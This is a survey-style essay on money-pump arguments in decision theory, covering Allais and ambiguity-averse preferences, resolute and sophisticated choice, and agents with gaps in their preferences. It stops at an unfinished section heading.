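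Suppose that refusing to pay the penny were rational. She would then reach the second offer without having made a mistake, and would still trust herself. If refusing that offer were rational too, she would expect to take the three-lump cup. But she prefers two lumps to three, so refusing would not be rational, and she would take the two-lump cup. She knows this at the start, and she prefers paying the penny to having two lumps. So refusing to pay is not rational.

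This proof assumes only that, as long as she has made no irrational choice, she remains rational and expects to remain so. It works because each choice that backward induction recommends would be her last. The same is true in the pump against the example agent's sure million. If refusing the fee were rational, the agent would expect to take the gamble if E occurred, so she would do better to pay.

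The loss can also be large. If a one-cent difference in price never changes the coffee drinker's preferences, a longer series of offers can lead her to pay over $1,000,000 at the start.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended another strategy, called self-regulation. Where possible, the agent avoids any option that might lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full range of results. The coffee drinker would never choose "one lump minus a penny" from the full range, so she would refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that, by the proof above, refusing is still irrational. He also constructs a pump that self-regulation can't stop.

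In the coffee example, suppose the drinker starts with a ticket that gives her an equal chance of each cup. After the draw, the exploiter will offer to swap her cup for the one she prefers to it, for two pennies, and she would accept whichever cup she had. These swaps would leave her with the same equal chance of each cup, but two pennies poorer, so she does better to pay one penny at the start to cancel the later offer. Self-regulation doesn't help, because both options leave her worse off than keeping the ticket for free. Fishburn suggested that an agent with cyclic preferences might be content with such a ticket, but this pump still works on her if someone can approach her after the draw.

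Gustafsson uses the same idea against Allais preferences. Suppose the example agent's prospects depend on a coin toss. On heads it gets an 11% chance of $1 million, and on tails it gets the 89/10/1 gamble. After the toss, the exploiter will offer a swap for a fee of 0.006. On heads, the swap gives the agent a 10% chance of $5 million, which it values 0.0079 more highly. On tails, the swap gives it $1 million for certain, which it values 0.0099 more highly. The agent would accept either swap.

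Before the toss, however, the agent has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps. It expects to pay 0.006 for them, so it will pay 0.003 now to prevent the later offer.

This argument relies on the two Allais choices and on the dominance principle that a gamble becomes worse if every prize is made smaller and the chances stay the same. Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, had already made a related argument against Allais preferences and Ellsberg preferences, the ambiguity-averse preferences in the urn example.

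### Is the agent irrational if it pays?

In each of these pumps, paying at the start is the best the agent can do. It can't get the free option because it can't make its later self refuse. Some philosophers conclude that the loss is no sign of irrationality. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is reasonable given the agent's preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves because they prevent the agent from getting the free option.

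Rabinowicz, who invented the pump with repeated offers, does not think it proves cyclic preferences irrational. He compares the agent to a married couple with shared assets. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while the husband prefers Z to Y. An exploiter can trade with each in turn and leave them with what they had, minus his fees, even though neither spouse has cyclic preferences. On this view, the ability to coordinate with one's later selves is desirable but not rationally required.

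The comparison is less convincing for the coffee drinker, because spouses have different preferences and she has the same ones throughout. The example agent is somewhere in between, because its utilities and attitude to risk never change but its ranking of the million and the gamble does.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma has a different objection, which Gustafsson discusses. She says the argument relies on two standards, neither of which supports both of its parts. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should always pursue what it now prefers among the options still open, while calling the result a loss makes sense if the agent should do well by its preferences over the options it had at the start. Gustafsson answers that the two standards never conflict for expected-utility maximisers, so an agent that has to violate one of them is irrational. But this reply works only if rationality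 requires meeting both standards, which someone who accepts Thoma's objection can deny.

### Ambiguity aversion and the announcement about the urns

Ambiguity-averse agents, who prefer bets with known odds, may also pay to avoid free information. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*), Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that an exploiter can pump them under very general conditions.

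One of their examples involves two urns of red and black balls. The known urn is exactly half red, and the unknown urn contains the two colours in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball from each. A ticket pays $100 if the ball from a particular urn has a particular colour. An ambiguity-averse agent has two preferences:

- It prefers a ticket on red from the known urn to a ticket on red from the unknown urn.
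- It prefers a ticket on black from the known urn to a ticket on black from the unknown urn.

In general, if proposition H is less ambiguous than proposition U, the agent prefers a bet on H to one on U, and a bet against H to one against U. Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and remain so when it learns something. They don't assume that it assigns probabilities to the colours.

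Their main premise about learning is called Learning Elimination. Once the agent has learned something (other than a proposition it treated as negligible), its preferences between bets depend only on what the bets pay in the cases that remain possible. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 500, and you learn that the number is either 5 or 18. To compare two tickets, you need to know only what they pay on 5 and 18.

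Learning Elimination is distinct from Savage's sure-thing principle, which restricts preferences before the agent learns anything and which defenders of ambiguity aversion already reject. Many theories that reject the sure-thing principle, including Buchak's, are compatible with Learning Elimination.

The four tickets pay as follows:

| Ticket | Both red | Both black | Known red, unknown black | Known black, unknown red |
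|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known urn, red | $100 | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Unknown urn, red | $100 | 0 | 0 | $100 |
| Known urn, black | 0 | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Unknown urn, black | 0 | $100 | $100 | 0 |

Suppose someone is about to announce whether the two balls match. If they match, the two red tickets pay the same, and so do the two black tickets. By Learning Elimination, the agent will then be indifferent between the urns for each colour.

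If the balls differ in color, the known-red ticket pays exactly when the unknown-black ticket does, and the known-black ticket pays exactly when the unknown-red ticket does. By completeness, the agent will then either strictly prefer known-black to unknown-black or like unknown-black at least as much as known-black.

Suppose that when the balls differ, the agent strictly prefers known-black to unknown-black. Learning Elimination lets us replace each ticket with the one that now pays the same, so the agent also strictly prefers unknown-red to known-red. If the balls match, it is indifferent between the red tickets. Its original preference for known-red will therefore disappear whatever the announcement is. Suppose instead that when the balls differ, the agent likes unknown-black at least as much as known-black. It is indifferent between the black tickets if the balls match, so its original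 preference for known-black will disappear whatever the announcement is.

So for at least one colour, the agent now prefers the known urn but can foresee that it will like the unknown urn at least as much once it hears the announcement. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal.

To turn the reversal into a pump, suppose the colour is red and the agent would pay a little over $2 to have the known-red ticket instead of the unknown-red one. It starts with a known-red ticket that carries a $1 charge, payable whatever happens. The exploiter offers to let it pay another dollar now to keep this ticket without hearing the announcement. If it refuses, it will hear the announcement and can then swap its ticket for an unknown-red ticket that carries no charge.

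After either announcement, the agent would like the unknown-red ticket at least as much as a known-red ticket with no charge. It would therefore strictly prefer the unknown-red ticket to the one it holds, and would swap. But at the start, it prefers the known-red ticket with $2 in charges to the unknown-red ticket, so it foresees the swap and pays the extra dollar to avoid it. It could have kept its original ticket by refusing both offers.

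The tree has one choice node at the start and one after each announcement. If refusing to pay were rational, the agent would reach the later nodes without a mistake, choose rationally there and end up with the unknown-red ticket. The agent foresees this and prefers to pay, so refusing isn't rational. As in the pump that charges the coffee drinker at the start, the argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after an irrational choice.

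A similar argument works for agents that prefer ambiguous bets, and naive agents can be exploited with a different decision tree. The argument assumes that a small enough charge never reverses a strict preference, so it excludes agents that use ambiguity only to break ties. But Elga and Gustafsson point out that such agents behave like some expected-utility maximisers.

### Which premise could a defender of ambiguity aversion reject?

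Earlier results left more room for a defence. In 1988 Teddy Seidenfeld showed that ambiguity-averse agents can end up with a lottery that they initially considered worse than something they could have guaranteed. He assumed that they compare lotteries whose probabilities are partly given from outside, satisfy continuity and stochastic dominance, and use the strong form of backward induction, which requires them to trust their own rationality even after irrational choices. A defender could reject that form of backward induction or one of the conditions on lotteries.

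In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein gave an example in which a naive ambiguity-averse agent makes choices that leave it worse off whatever happens. They thought that sophisticated choice would avoid the problem, but Elga and Gustafsson's agent pays even though it is sophisticated.

One could still reject completeness. On some theories of ambiguity, including Isaac Levi's and Truman Bewley's, the agent has gaps in its preferences where the evidence is ambiguous, so the argument does not apply to it. Gustafsson argues separately against such gaps.

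An agent with complete preferences that always chooses what it prefers at the time would have to give up Learning Elimination to avoid the loss. It could then still prefer the known urn for both colours after learning that the balls differ. But it would have to treat the known-red and unknown-black tickets differently, even though they pay the same in every remaining case. This violates separability, because what a ticket would have paid if the balls had matched would still matter to the agent after it had learned that they didn't. The agent could instead keep Learning Elimination and resolve at the start to refuse the swap, even though it will later prefer to accept.

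A defender of ambiguity aversion can accept all the premises and still deny that paying to avoid the announcement is irrational. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that inferring irrationality from exploitation takes further argument, including a proof that suitable preferences without ambiguity aversion are safe from such pumps.

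## Can the agent keep its preferences by sticking to a plan?

A sophisticated agent pays to avoid later offers because it expects to accept them and can't make its later self refuse. It wouldn't need to pay if it could rely on itself to carry out the plan it likes best at the start. But to stick to that plan, it has to give up a principle that most money-pump arguments assume. We can identify this principle from a theorem that Peter Hammond published in 1988.

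### Hammond's theorem

Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if its plans agree with its later preferences (dynamic consistency) and it considers only what is still possible (separability, which he called consequentialism).

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, restates the theorem for agents with complete, transitive and continuous preferences. She also makes explicit the assumption that only overall probabilities matter (reduction of compound lotteries).

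The proof starts with any lotteries A, B and C. Suppose a chance event gives the agent C with probability 1 − p and otherwise lets it choose between A and B.

1. By separability, if the agent gets to choose, it ranks A and B as it would if C had never been possible.
2. By dynamic consistency, it ranks the plan of choosing A and the plan of choosing B in the same way before the chance event.
3. By reduction, these plans are simply the lotteries that give A or B with probability p and C otherwise.

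So the agent obeys the independence axiom, meaning it likes A at least as much as B exactly when it likes the mixture of A and C at least as much as the mixture of B and C.

The example agent can't satisfy all of these conditions. Suppose that if E occurs, it again chooses between $1 million and the gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If E doesn't occur, it gets $1 million in one version of the problem and nothing in the other. Before the draw, it values its two plans as follows:

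| If E doesn't occur | Plan to take the million | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 0.9901 |
| Nothing | 0.0121 | 0.02 |

Once E has occurred, separability requires the agent to make the same choice in both versions. The agent values the million at 1 and the gamble at 1.653, so it gambles. This matches its plan in the second version but conflicts with its plan in the first.

### Which premise could the agent give up?

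Hammond regarded separability as a requirement of rationality, so he took the theorem to support independence. Etchart-Vincent argues that the usual case against non-EU agents rests on premises these agents can reject. An agent that gives up either separability or reduction can violate independence and still be dynamically consistent.

An agent that gives up reduction could first value the choice it will face if E occurs, and then treat that value as a prize in the earlier lottery. If the example agent did this in the first version, the plan of gambling would be worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.653 = 1.0079, so it would plan to gamble and then do so. But it would still value the same overall chances at only 0.9901 if they came in a single draw. People often violate reduction in experiments, as Etchart-Vincent notes, but it is hard to see why the number of draws should matter to an agent that cares only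 about how much money it ends up with.

Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, wants to keep both conditions and change the way theorists apply dynamic consistency. He imagines an investor in a company that is testing a drug. She knows that the drug has a 1/3 chance of regular results, but has no information about how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad results. Like most people in the urn example, she prefers known odds, so she has two preferences:

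- She would rather have $10 million if the results are good or bad than $10 million if they are regular or bad.
- She would rather have $10 million if the results are regular than $10 million if they are good.

Suppose the company announces that the results aren't bad. Both choices are now between a bet on regular results and a bet on good ones. Separability requires her to choose the same way in both, so one of her original preferences conflicts with her preference after the announcement.

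Hill replies that this makes her inconsistent only if she had expected to learn exactly whether the results were bad. If she thought the company might also announce nothing, her original choice was a plan for that case too. She could then prefer one bet after the announcement and the other after silence, so her original preference would match one of her later ones, whichever bet it favored. Hill also proves that if she is dynamically consistent and expects only this announcement, her beliefs can't produce the original pair of preferences. He thinks someone with that pair is probably picturing a different decision tree from the theorist's.

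This reply is good against a theorist who has only guessed what the investor expects. It is less helpful against a money pump, because the exploiter can describe all the offers in advance. Ambiguity-averse agents would then have to lose their ambiguity aversion on hearing the description. Hill's results are also about unknown probabilities, whereas the example agent knows that E has a probability of 11% and that it will learn whether E has occurred. Its plan and its later preference therefore still conflict.

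### What resolute choice achieves

That leaves separability, which the philosopher Edward McClennen gives up in his theory of resolute choice (*Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, 1990). If the example agent is resolute in the first version above, it sticks to its plan and takes the million when E occurs, even though it then values the gamble at 1.653.

Resolve helps the agent in each of the situations in which foresight was costly:

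| Situation | Sophisticated agent | Resolute agent |
|---|---|---|
| It will get the gamble if E occurs, and can pay 0.005 to get $1 million instead | Refuses, because it would buy the gamble back: 0.9901 | Pays and keeps the million: 0.995 |
| It has $1 million for certain, and can pay 0.005 to prevent a later offer to swap it for the gamble | Pays: 0.995 | Refuses to pay, and refuses the swap if E occurs: 1 |
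| It must choose between the million and the gamble after learning that E has occurred | Gambles: 0.9901 | Takes the million: 1 |

An agent that prefers more to less and compares whole plans never adopts a plan if another available plan would leave it better off whatever happens. This is also how resolute choice stops the pump with the coin toss, in which a sophisticated agent pays 0.003 to prevent the later offer of a swap for 0.006, leaving it with 0.302. A resolute agent would plan to refuse the swap on heads and accept it on tails, where the swap gives it $1 million for certain. This plan is worth about 0.306, compared with 0.305 for refusing the swap either way.

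When an exploiter threatens to offer a swap, the resolute agent does better than the sophisticated one whatever happens, because it doesn't pay the fee. Without an exploiter, when the agent has to choose after learning that E has occurred, taking the million isn't better in every case, because the gamble would have paid $5 million ten times out of eleven. The resolute plan is then better only according to the agent's attitude to risk before the draw.

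### Machina's argument that past risks matter

The economist Mark Machina reached a similar conclusion in 1989 with a different argument. He argued that a non-EU agent has no reason to accept separability over time, because separability is a version of the principle the agent rejects when it violates independence. An agent that cares about how the parts of a lottery fit together needn't stop caring when one part fails to occur.

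Etchart-Vincent retells his best-known example. A mother has one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the gift. She refuses, because he has already had his chance.

On Machina's view, a risk the agent has already run still counts when it values what is left. If E occurs, the example agent values each option as part of the lottery it faced at the start. Suppose it would have got $1 million had E not occurred. Taking the million then makes the whole lottery a sure $1 million, worth 1, while gambling makes it the 89/10/1 gamble, worth 0.9901, so the agent prefers to take the million. If it would have got nothing had E not occurred, taking the million is worth 0.0121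 and gambling is worth 0.02, so it prefers to gamble.

McClennen's agent and Machina's agent behave in the same way, but McClennen's has to overrule its desire for the gamble. Machina's agent doesn't want the gamble, so it needs no willpower, but it has to treat two otherwise identical situations differently because of something that didn't happen.

The story of the mother may make this look more natural than it is. She cares about fairness, so one could describe the outcomes as "Abigail gets the gift after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the gift without one", and then she needn't violate independence. The example agent, by contrast, cares only about money, and if E occurs, what it would have received otherwise doesn't affect how much it can get now. A defender of Machina could say that the agent wanted a guarantee, and that it never had one if it was going to gamble when E occurred. The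 question of whether this is a good reason to refuse the gamble after the draw is close to the original dispute about independence.

Both approaches also need a starting point. An agent that has taken risks all its life has to decide which of them still count, or from what moment to judge its plans. In a decision tree, the starting point is the first node, but an agent's life usually has no equivalent.

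### Does a resolute agent act against its own preferences?

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks what an agent does when it sticks to a plan. He finds six accounts in the literature and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments.

On the most direct account, the agent follows the plan even though it prefers not to. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because the descriptions of the final outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about. If it still prefers the gamble, it has no reason to take the million. One might answer that by being resolute, the agent avoided paying the exploiter 0.005. Gustafsson's response to this kind of argument is that the benefit was a reason to adopt the plan, not to follow it once E has occurred. By then, paying the exploiter is no longer an option, and the agent is choosing between the million and something it likes better.

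This is a strong objection to McClennen's agent, which admits to preferring the gamble. It doesn't apply to Machina's, which prefers the million.

Gustafsson has two replies to the suggestion that the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. First, if an agent has to change its preferences to escape exploitation, this suggests that something was wrong with the original ones. Second, changing one's preferences is an extra option that the original decision tree doesn't contain. If it is available, it may have drawbacks, and if these are bad enough, the agent does better to let itself be exploited.

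The first of these points matters less for an agent that only wants to avoid losses, because it need not defend its original preferences. It would have to prefer the million to the gamble when E occurs, but could keep its usual attitude to risk everywhere else. The point about cost still matters, because in this situation the agent never gains more than 0.0099 by securing the million.

Gustafsson has similar objections to the idea that adopting a plan prevents the agent from departing from it. People who decide to refuse an offer can usually still accept it. If the agent can remove its later options, doing so is again an extra option, and the agent may have to give something up to take it.

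The remaining possibility is that the agent cares about keeping to its plans, or about not being exploited. Some authors describe this as a second-order preference, but Gustafsson thinks it belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, so that "a million, having kept to the plan" is a different outcome from "a million". He asks why an agent should care about a past decision once the reasons for it have lapsed. He thinks caring about having missed a free option is like caring about any other sunk cost.

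One could object that at the start of a pump the agent hasn't missed anything yet. Gustafsson answers that the agent can already predict it won't end up with the free option. Once it refuses to pay, it can no longer be exploited, so even a strong dislike of exploitation would give it no reason to turn down the later offers. It should therefore regard the free option as lost from the start.

This argument depends on what an agent may reasonably care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that he is going beyond a purely formal theory, which would place no limits on that. An agent that just does value keeping its plans isn't inconsistent, and it is hard to exploit. (His sixth account, on which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to, can't help the example agent, which does prefer not to. It matters for agents with gaps in their preferences.)

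### An exchange about resolute choice in 2026

*On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses resolute choice to argue that we should abandon expected utility theory. The post points out that under Hammond's theorem, independence is sufficient for avoiding money pumps, given the other conditions, but not necessary, because an agent can give up separability instead.

The main example comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. It recommends choosing the strategy that makes one's wealth grow fastest over a long period. This means maximising expected log wealth if gains and losses multiply wealth, and expected wealth if they add to it. According to the post, an agent that follows this advice is naturally resolute, because it evaluates a whole series of bets at once and then sticks to its strategy.

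Thornley commented that the post didn't deal with the arguments against resolute choice. He summarised Gustafsson's chapter as a dilemma in which a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or changes them, and changing them doesn't defend the ones it had. The author replied that an agent following ergodicity economics does neither, because its preferences have always been about its whole financial future and favour the same strategy at every point.

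This is much like Machina's answer, and it avoids the dilemma. But another reader objected that the example doesn't show that resoluteness is reasonable, because every dynamically consistent agent sticks to its plans, including an expected-utility maximiser. To support the post's argument, the example would have to include a point where the agent would abandon its strategy if it considered only what was still possible, but sticks to it anyway. The post doesn't provide one. When gains and losses multiply wealth, an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility makes the same choices as the agent in the example, and it satisfies separability.

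The same reader found a problem with the post's defence of Allais preferences. Its author argues that someone with a large safety net can reasonably take more risk elsewhere. In the Allais paradox, people do the opposite. They choose the safer option when the 89% chance common to both options would give them $1 million, and the riskier option when it would give them nothing.

The reader also questioned why anyone would object to money pumps but not to violations of separability. A money pump leaves the agent with less than it could have had, and an agent that violates separability likewise knowingly takes an option when it could have one it likes better. This comparison holds for McClennen's agent, but Machina's would deny that it likes the other option better.

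The author drew support from a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, a decision theory researcher. Garrabrant observed that arguments for expected utility assume that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds where you would have observed something else. He thinks this is a mistake. An "updateless" agent, which chooses a policy for all possible observations and keeps judging it as a whole, still cares about those worlds. If Garrabrant is right, the example agent has a reason to take the million after E occurs, because it still cares about the policy as a whole. But an agent also needs a reason to be updateless, and avoiding exploitation is only part of such a reason.

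### Would the agent's later selves cooperate?

Even if sticking to a plan is rational, an agent may be unable to do it. McClennen answered this by treating the agent as a series of selves, one for each time it chooses. Like people who make an agreement, these selves can all gain by cooperating. He thought that an agent can stick to a plan when both its earlier and later selves can expect to benefit from doing so.

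The example agent meets this condition only in some cases. When the exploiter threatens to offer a swap, the selves would have a million minus 0.005 without resolve and have the whole million with it, so the later self gains even if E occurs. But when the agent buys a contract that replaces the gamble with the million, the later self loses by cooperating. It has the million minus the fee, whereas without resolve the agent would have refused the contract and the later self would have had the gamble, worth 1.653.

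Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998) turns this picture into a procedure. He assumes that each self judges its options without regard to the past, but that all the selves want to avoid dominated plans. A dominated plan does worse than another available plan in some cases and better in none. Jaffray mainly has ambiguity-averse agents in mind, but the formula he uses also covers the example agent.

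One of his examples uses the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. After a coin toss, the agent can bet on red or, for a small bonus, on black (after heads) or yellow (after tails). Betting on black after heads and yellow after tails wins with probability exactly 1/3, whatever the mix of colours, so the agent likes this plan best before the toss. After the toss, the odds of black or yellow are unknown, so the agent prefers red. A sophisticated agent foresees this and settles for an option that pays the same prize as the plan in the same cases, but with half the bonus.

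The least demanding form of cooperation that Jaffray considers is "justifiable choice", in which each self takes only steps that belong to at least one undominated plan. This stops the agent from paying to avoid information or to return to a position it has already been in. Jaffray shows that the agent can still end up with a dominated plan, because steps from several undominated plans can combine into a dominated one.

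Justifiable choice would stop the example agent from paying the exploiter 0.005, because refusing both offers is better whatever happens. But it wouldn't stop the later self from accepting the gamble, because in some cases the gamble does better than anything else. The agent would therefore avoid a dominated plan but end up with the 89/10/1 gamble, which its initial preferences value at 0.9901, less than the 0.995 it would have had by paying.

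In a stronger form of cooperation, the selves choose only among complete plans that aren't dominated. Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect them to accept the sacrifices this requires, however large, so he also considers selves that will give up only a limited amount of value. The procedure can then fail, because every undominated plan may require some self to give up more than it will accept.

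The sacrifice needed to stick to a plan varies a great deal. To keep the sure million, the example agent's later self must give up 0.653, while the earlier self gains at most 0.0099, about 66 times less. In the pump with the coin toss, the self that must refuse the swap on heads gives up only 0.0019, and the resolute plan is worth about 0.004 more at the start than paying the exploiter. A self with modest willpower might make the second sacrifice but not the first.

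Etchart-Vincent reviews some reasons to doubt that people can be resolute at will. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, someone will pay you a fortune tonight if you intend to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. You know you will have no reason to drink it once you have been paid, so it is unclear whether you can form the intention. The example agent may find it equally hard to intend to refuse the gamble. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that resolve, like falling asleep, may get harder the more you try.

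On the other side, the psychologist George Ainslie described how people make private rules for themselves. Someone who breaks such a rule once has reason to expect to break it again, so giving in to a single temptation risks all the rule's future benefits. Etchart-Vincent finds this convincing and considers resolve a real human ability. But she concedes that in the few experiments on the question, from 1998 and 2000, people largely satisfied separability and systematically violated dynamic consistency, behaving more often like naive or sophisticated agents than like resolute ones.

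Resolve also takes more calculation. A sophisticated agent can work backwards through the tree one choice at a time, whereas a resolute agent has to compare whole plans. Ten independent yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 plans.

### When is resolve cheap?

An agent that can't rely on willpower can change its future options in advance. When Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Etchart-Vincent doesn't count this as resolve in the strict sense, because it changes the options instead of overcoming a temptation. It can also cost money that a truly resolute agent would save, such as the subscription to a slimming club. But it achieves the same result without requiring the agent to act against its preferences.

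A contract can make the example agent stick to its plan. Suppose the agent promises to pay a third party a penalty worth more than 0.653 if it ever swaps the million for the gamble. If E occurs, it will then prefer to keep the million. The agent never pays the penalty, so the contract is worth having if drawing it up and enforcing it costs less than the exploiter's fee. The exploiter would be a poor choice of third party, because after E occurs he and the agent would both be happy to cancel the contract.

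Reputation can help an agent that expects many similar offers, because exploiters who see it turn down swaps have no reason to expect it to pay them to withhold one. But to make up for giving up the gamble once, the example agent would have to avoid about 131 later fees of 0.005, and more to make up for the other gambles it would have to refuse. Reputation helps much more when each temptation is small, as it is after the coin toss.

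The agent can also fix a rule in advance and have someone else apply it. A trustee instructed to keep the million won't be tempted by the gamble. The rule must cover offers that nobody foresaw, and the agent must be unable to change the trustee's instructions after E occurs, because otherwise it will tell the trustee to gamble.

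## Must an agent with gaps in its preferences fill them?

Resolve is hard for the example agent because it sometimes has to turn down options it prefers. An agent with gaps in its preferences may find resolve easier, because when it has no preference between two options, it can stick to a plan without acting against any preference. The dispute is over whether sticking to plans protects such an agent well enough, or whether it would do better to fill the gaps.

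Thornley's agent has a gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, rather than indifference, because adding a dollar to the egg doesn't give it a preference. Suppose that charging it a dollar or two for either item doesn't give it one either. (In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson assumes that if a gap survives small losses on one side, it also survives them on the other.) If a dollar's difference always created a preference, the gap would make no practical difference. If each of an expected-utility maximiser's indifferences were replaced with such a gap, the agent would be no easier to exploit.

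### The souring pump and the sweetening pump

Suppose the agent has the egg. In the souring pump, which Gustafsson credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, it receives up to two offers:

1. It can swap the egg for the album.
2. If it does, it can swap the album for the egg minus a dollar.

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may make both and end up paying a dollar for the egg it started with. But it may also stop after the first swap. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing and thinks it is a poor way to make money, since the exploiter may only trade an album for an egg.

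The sweetening pump begins with the same offer, but then improves on the egg:

1. The agent can swap the egg for the album.
2. If it does, it can swap the album for the egg plus a dollar.

An agent that refuses the first offer keeps the plain egg when it could have had the egg and a dollar. It has followed a dominated strategy, even though nobody has taken anything from it.

### Rules for choosing across a gap

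In the 2019 post *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described an agent that won't swap anchovy pizza for mushroom pizza, or mushroom for anchovy. The agent keeps what it has unless an offer is strictly better. This rule stops the souring pump at the first offer, but it also prevents the agent from collecting the dollar in the sweetening pump. Wentworth thought such an agent need not follow a dominated strategy, but he withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell.

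Under Thornley's policy, an agent never chooses an option if it has already turned down another that it strictly prefers. After giving up the egg, the agent won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it ends up with the egg or the album. But the policy applies only to options the agent has already turned down, and in the sweetening pump, an agent that refuses the first offer has never had a chance to turn down the egg plus a dollar.

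Thornley later proposed the broader Caprice Rule, which covers both cases. Under it, the agent excludes any sequence of trades if it strictly prefers the result of another available sequence, and picks arbitrarily among the rest.

| Rule | Result of the souring pump | Result of the sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each offer alone and pick arbitrarily across gaps | Egg, album, or egg minus a dollar | Egg, album, or egg plus a dollar |
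| Keep what one has unless the offer is strictly better | Egg | Egg |
| Never choose an option worse than one already turned down | Egg or album | Egg, album, or egg plus a dollar |
| Caprice Rule | Egg or album | Album or egg plus a dollar |

Thornley argues that his backward-looking policy never makes the agent act against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and predicts its later choices. Suppose the agent has given up the egg and now has two options, one of which the policy forbids because it is worse than the egg. If the agent strictly preferred the forbidden option to the other one, then by transitivity both options would be worse than the egg, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept the egg. The proof doesn't cover surprise offers.

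### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

A cautious agent can also escape both pumps without remembering anything. It avoids any option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. In the souring pump, the agent keeps the egg because giving it up might leave the agent with the egg minus a dollar and can't get it anything it prefers to the egg. By the same rule, it swaps in the sweetening pump.

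Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this caution. Making both swaps in the souring pump is irrational, so if there is nothing wrong with the agent's preferences and beliefs, at least one of the swaps must be irrational. It can't be the second swap, of the album for the egg minus a dollar, because by separability only the remaining options matter, and the agent has no preference between them. So it must be the first swap, in which the agent gives up the egg. Whether that swap is irrational can't depend on what the agent does later, so it is irrational even for an agent that would go on to keep the album.

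Gustafsson then turns this caution against the agent. The exploiter announces four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Keep the egg and pay one dollar.
2. Keep the egg and pay two dollars.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

At the last offer the agent has no preference, so it might accept or refuse. If it refuses the free album at the third offer, it might therefore end up with the album minus a dollar, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and the agent might take either. So if it refuses the first offer, it might end up with the egg minus two dollars, and it won't get anything it prefers to the egg minus one dollar. It therefore pays the dollar at the first offer, although it could have kept the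 egg for free by refusing all four offers.

Thornley rejects separability. An agent that follows his policy won't pay two dollars to keep the egg after refusing to pay one, and won't pay for the album after turning it down when it was free. If it refuses the first offer, it can only end up with the egg or the album, so it has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson replies that once the agent has the album, the egg it gave up is a sunk cost. If it then pays to get the egg back, it should regret the first trade, not the second. He makes the same objection to resolute choice in general, but it has less force here. The example agent needs a reason to refuse a gamble it prefers, whereas the agent with the album has no preference either way. It has to decide on some other basis, and its past choices are as good a basis as a coin toss. If it knows that it will keep to the policy, it risks nothing by giving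 up the egg.

Thornley also asks a different question, namely what advanced artificial agents will do. An agent might reliably follow his policy whether or not rationality requires it.

### Do any theorems require complete preferences?

Thornley uses "coherence theorem" to mean a proof that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. The VNM theorem isn't one, and he argues that the other theorems cited for this claim aren't either. Savage's theorem and a related one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey only derive a representation from axioms, as the VNM theorem does. Dutch-book theorems do concern sure losses, but only for agents whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs, not preferences.

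The closest candidate is the complete class theorem. By this theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

One reader objected that informal statements of theorems always leave out some conditions, and offered a small coherence theorem of his own: if an agent sets a price on every swap and can't be money-pumped, its prices contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and that an agent that can price every swap already has no gaps in its preferences. By the end, the two agreed about what the theorems prove and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake.

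Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume completeness. Gaps may even give an agent a reason to violate independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if an agent has gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, independence conflicts with Negative Dominance. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

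Suppose an agent has no exact exchange rate between apples and oranges, but thinks that neither is worth more than twice as much as the other. If it compares lotteries by their expected value at every rate in this range, as many theories of incomplete preferences recommend, it prefers a coin toss between ten apples and ten oranges to a basket with four of each, because the toss yields five of each on average. But it doesn't prefer ten apples to the basket, since the basket is worth twelve apples if an orange is worth two. Likewise, it doesn't prefer ten oranges, since the basket is worth twelve oranges if an apple is worth two. The agent therefore violates Negative Dominance. Because of such conflicts, the paper looks for a theory that keeps the gaps and Negative Dominance but gives up independence.

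### Petersen's proof

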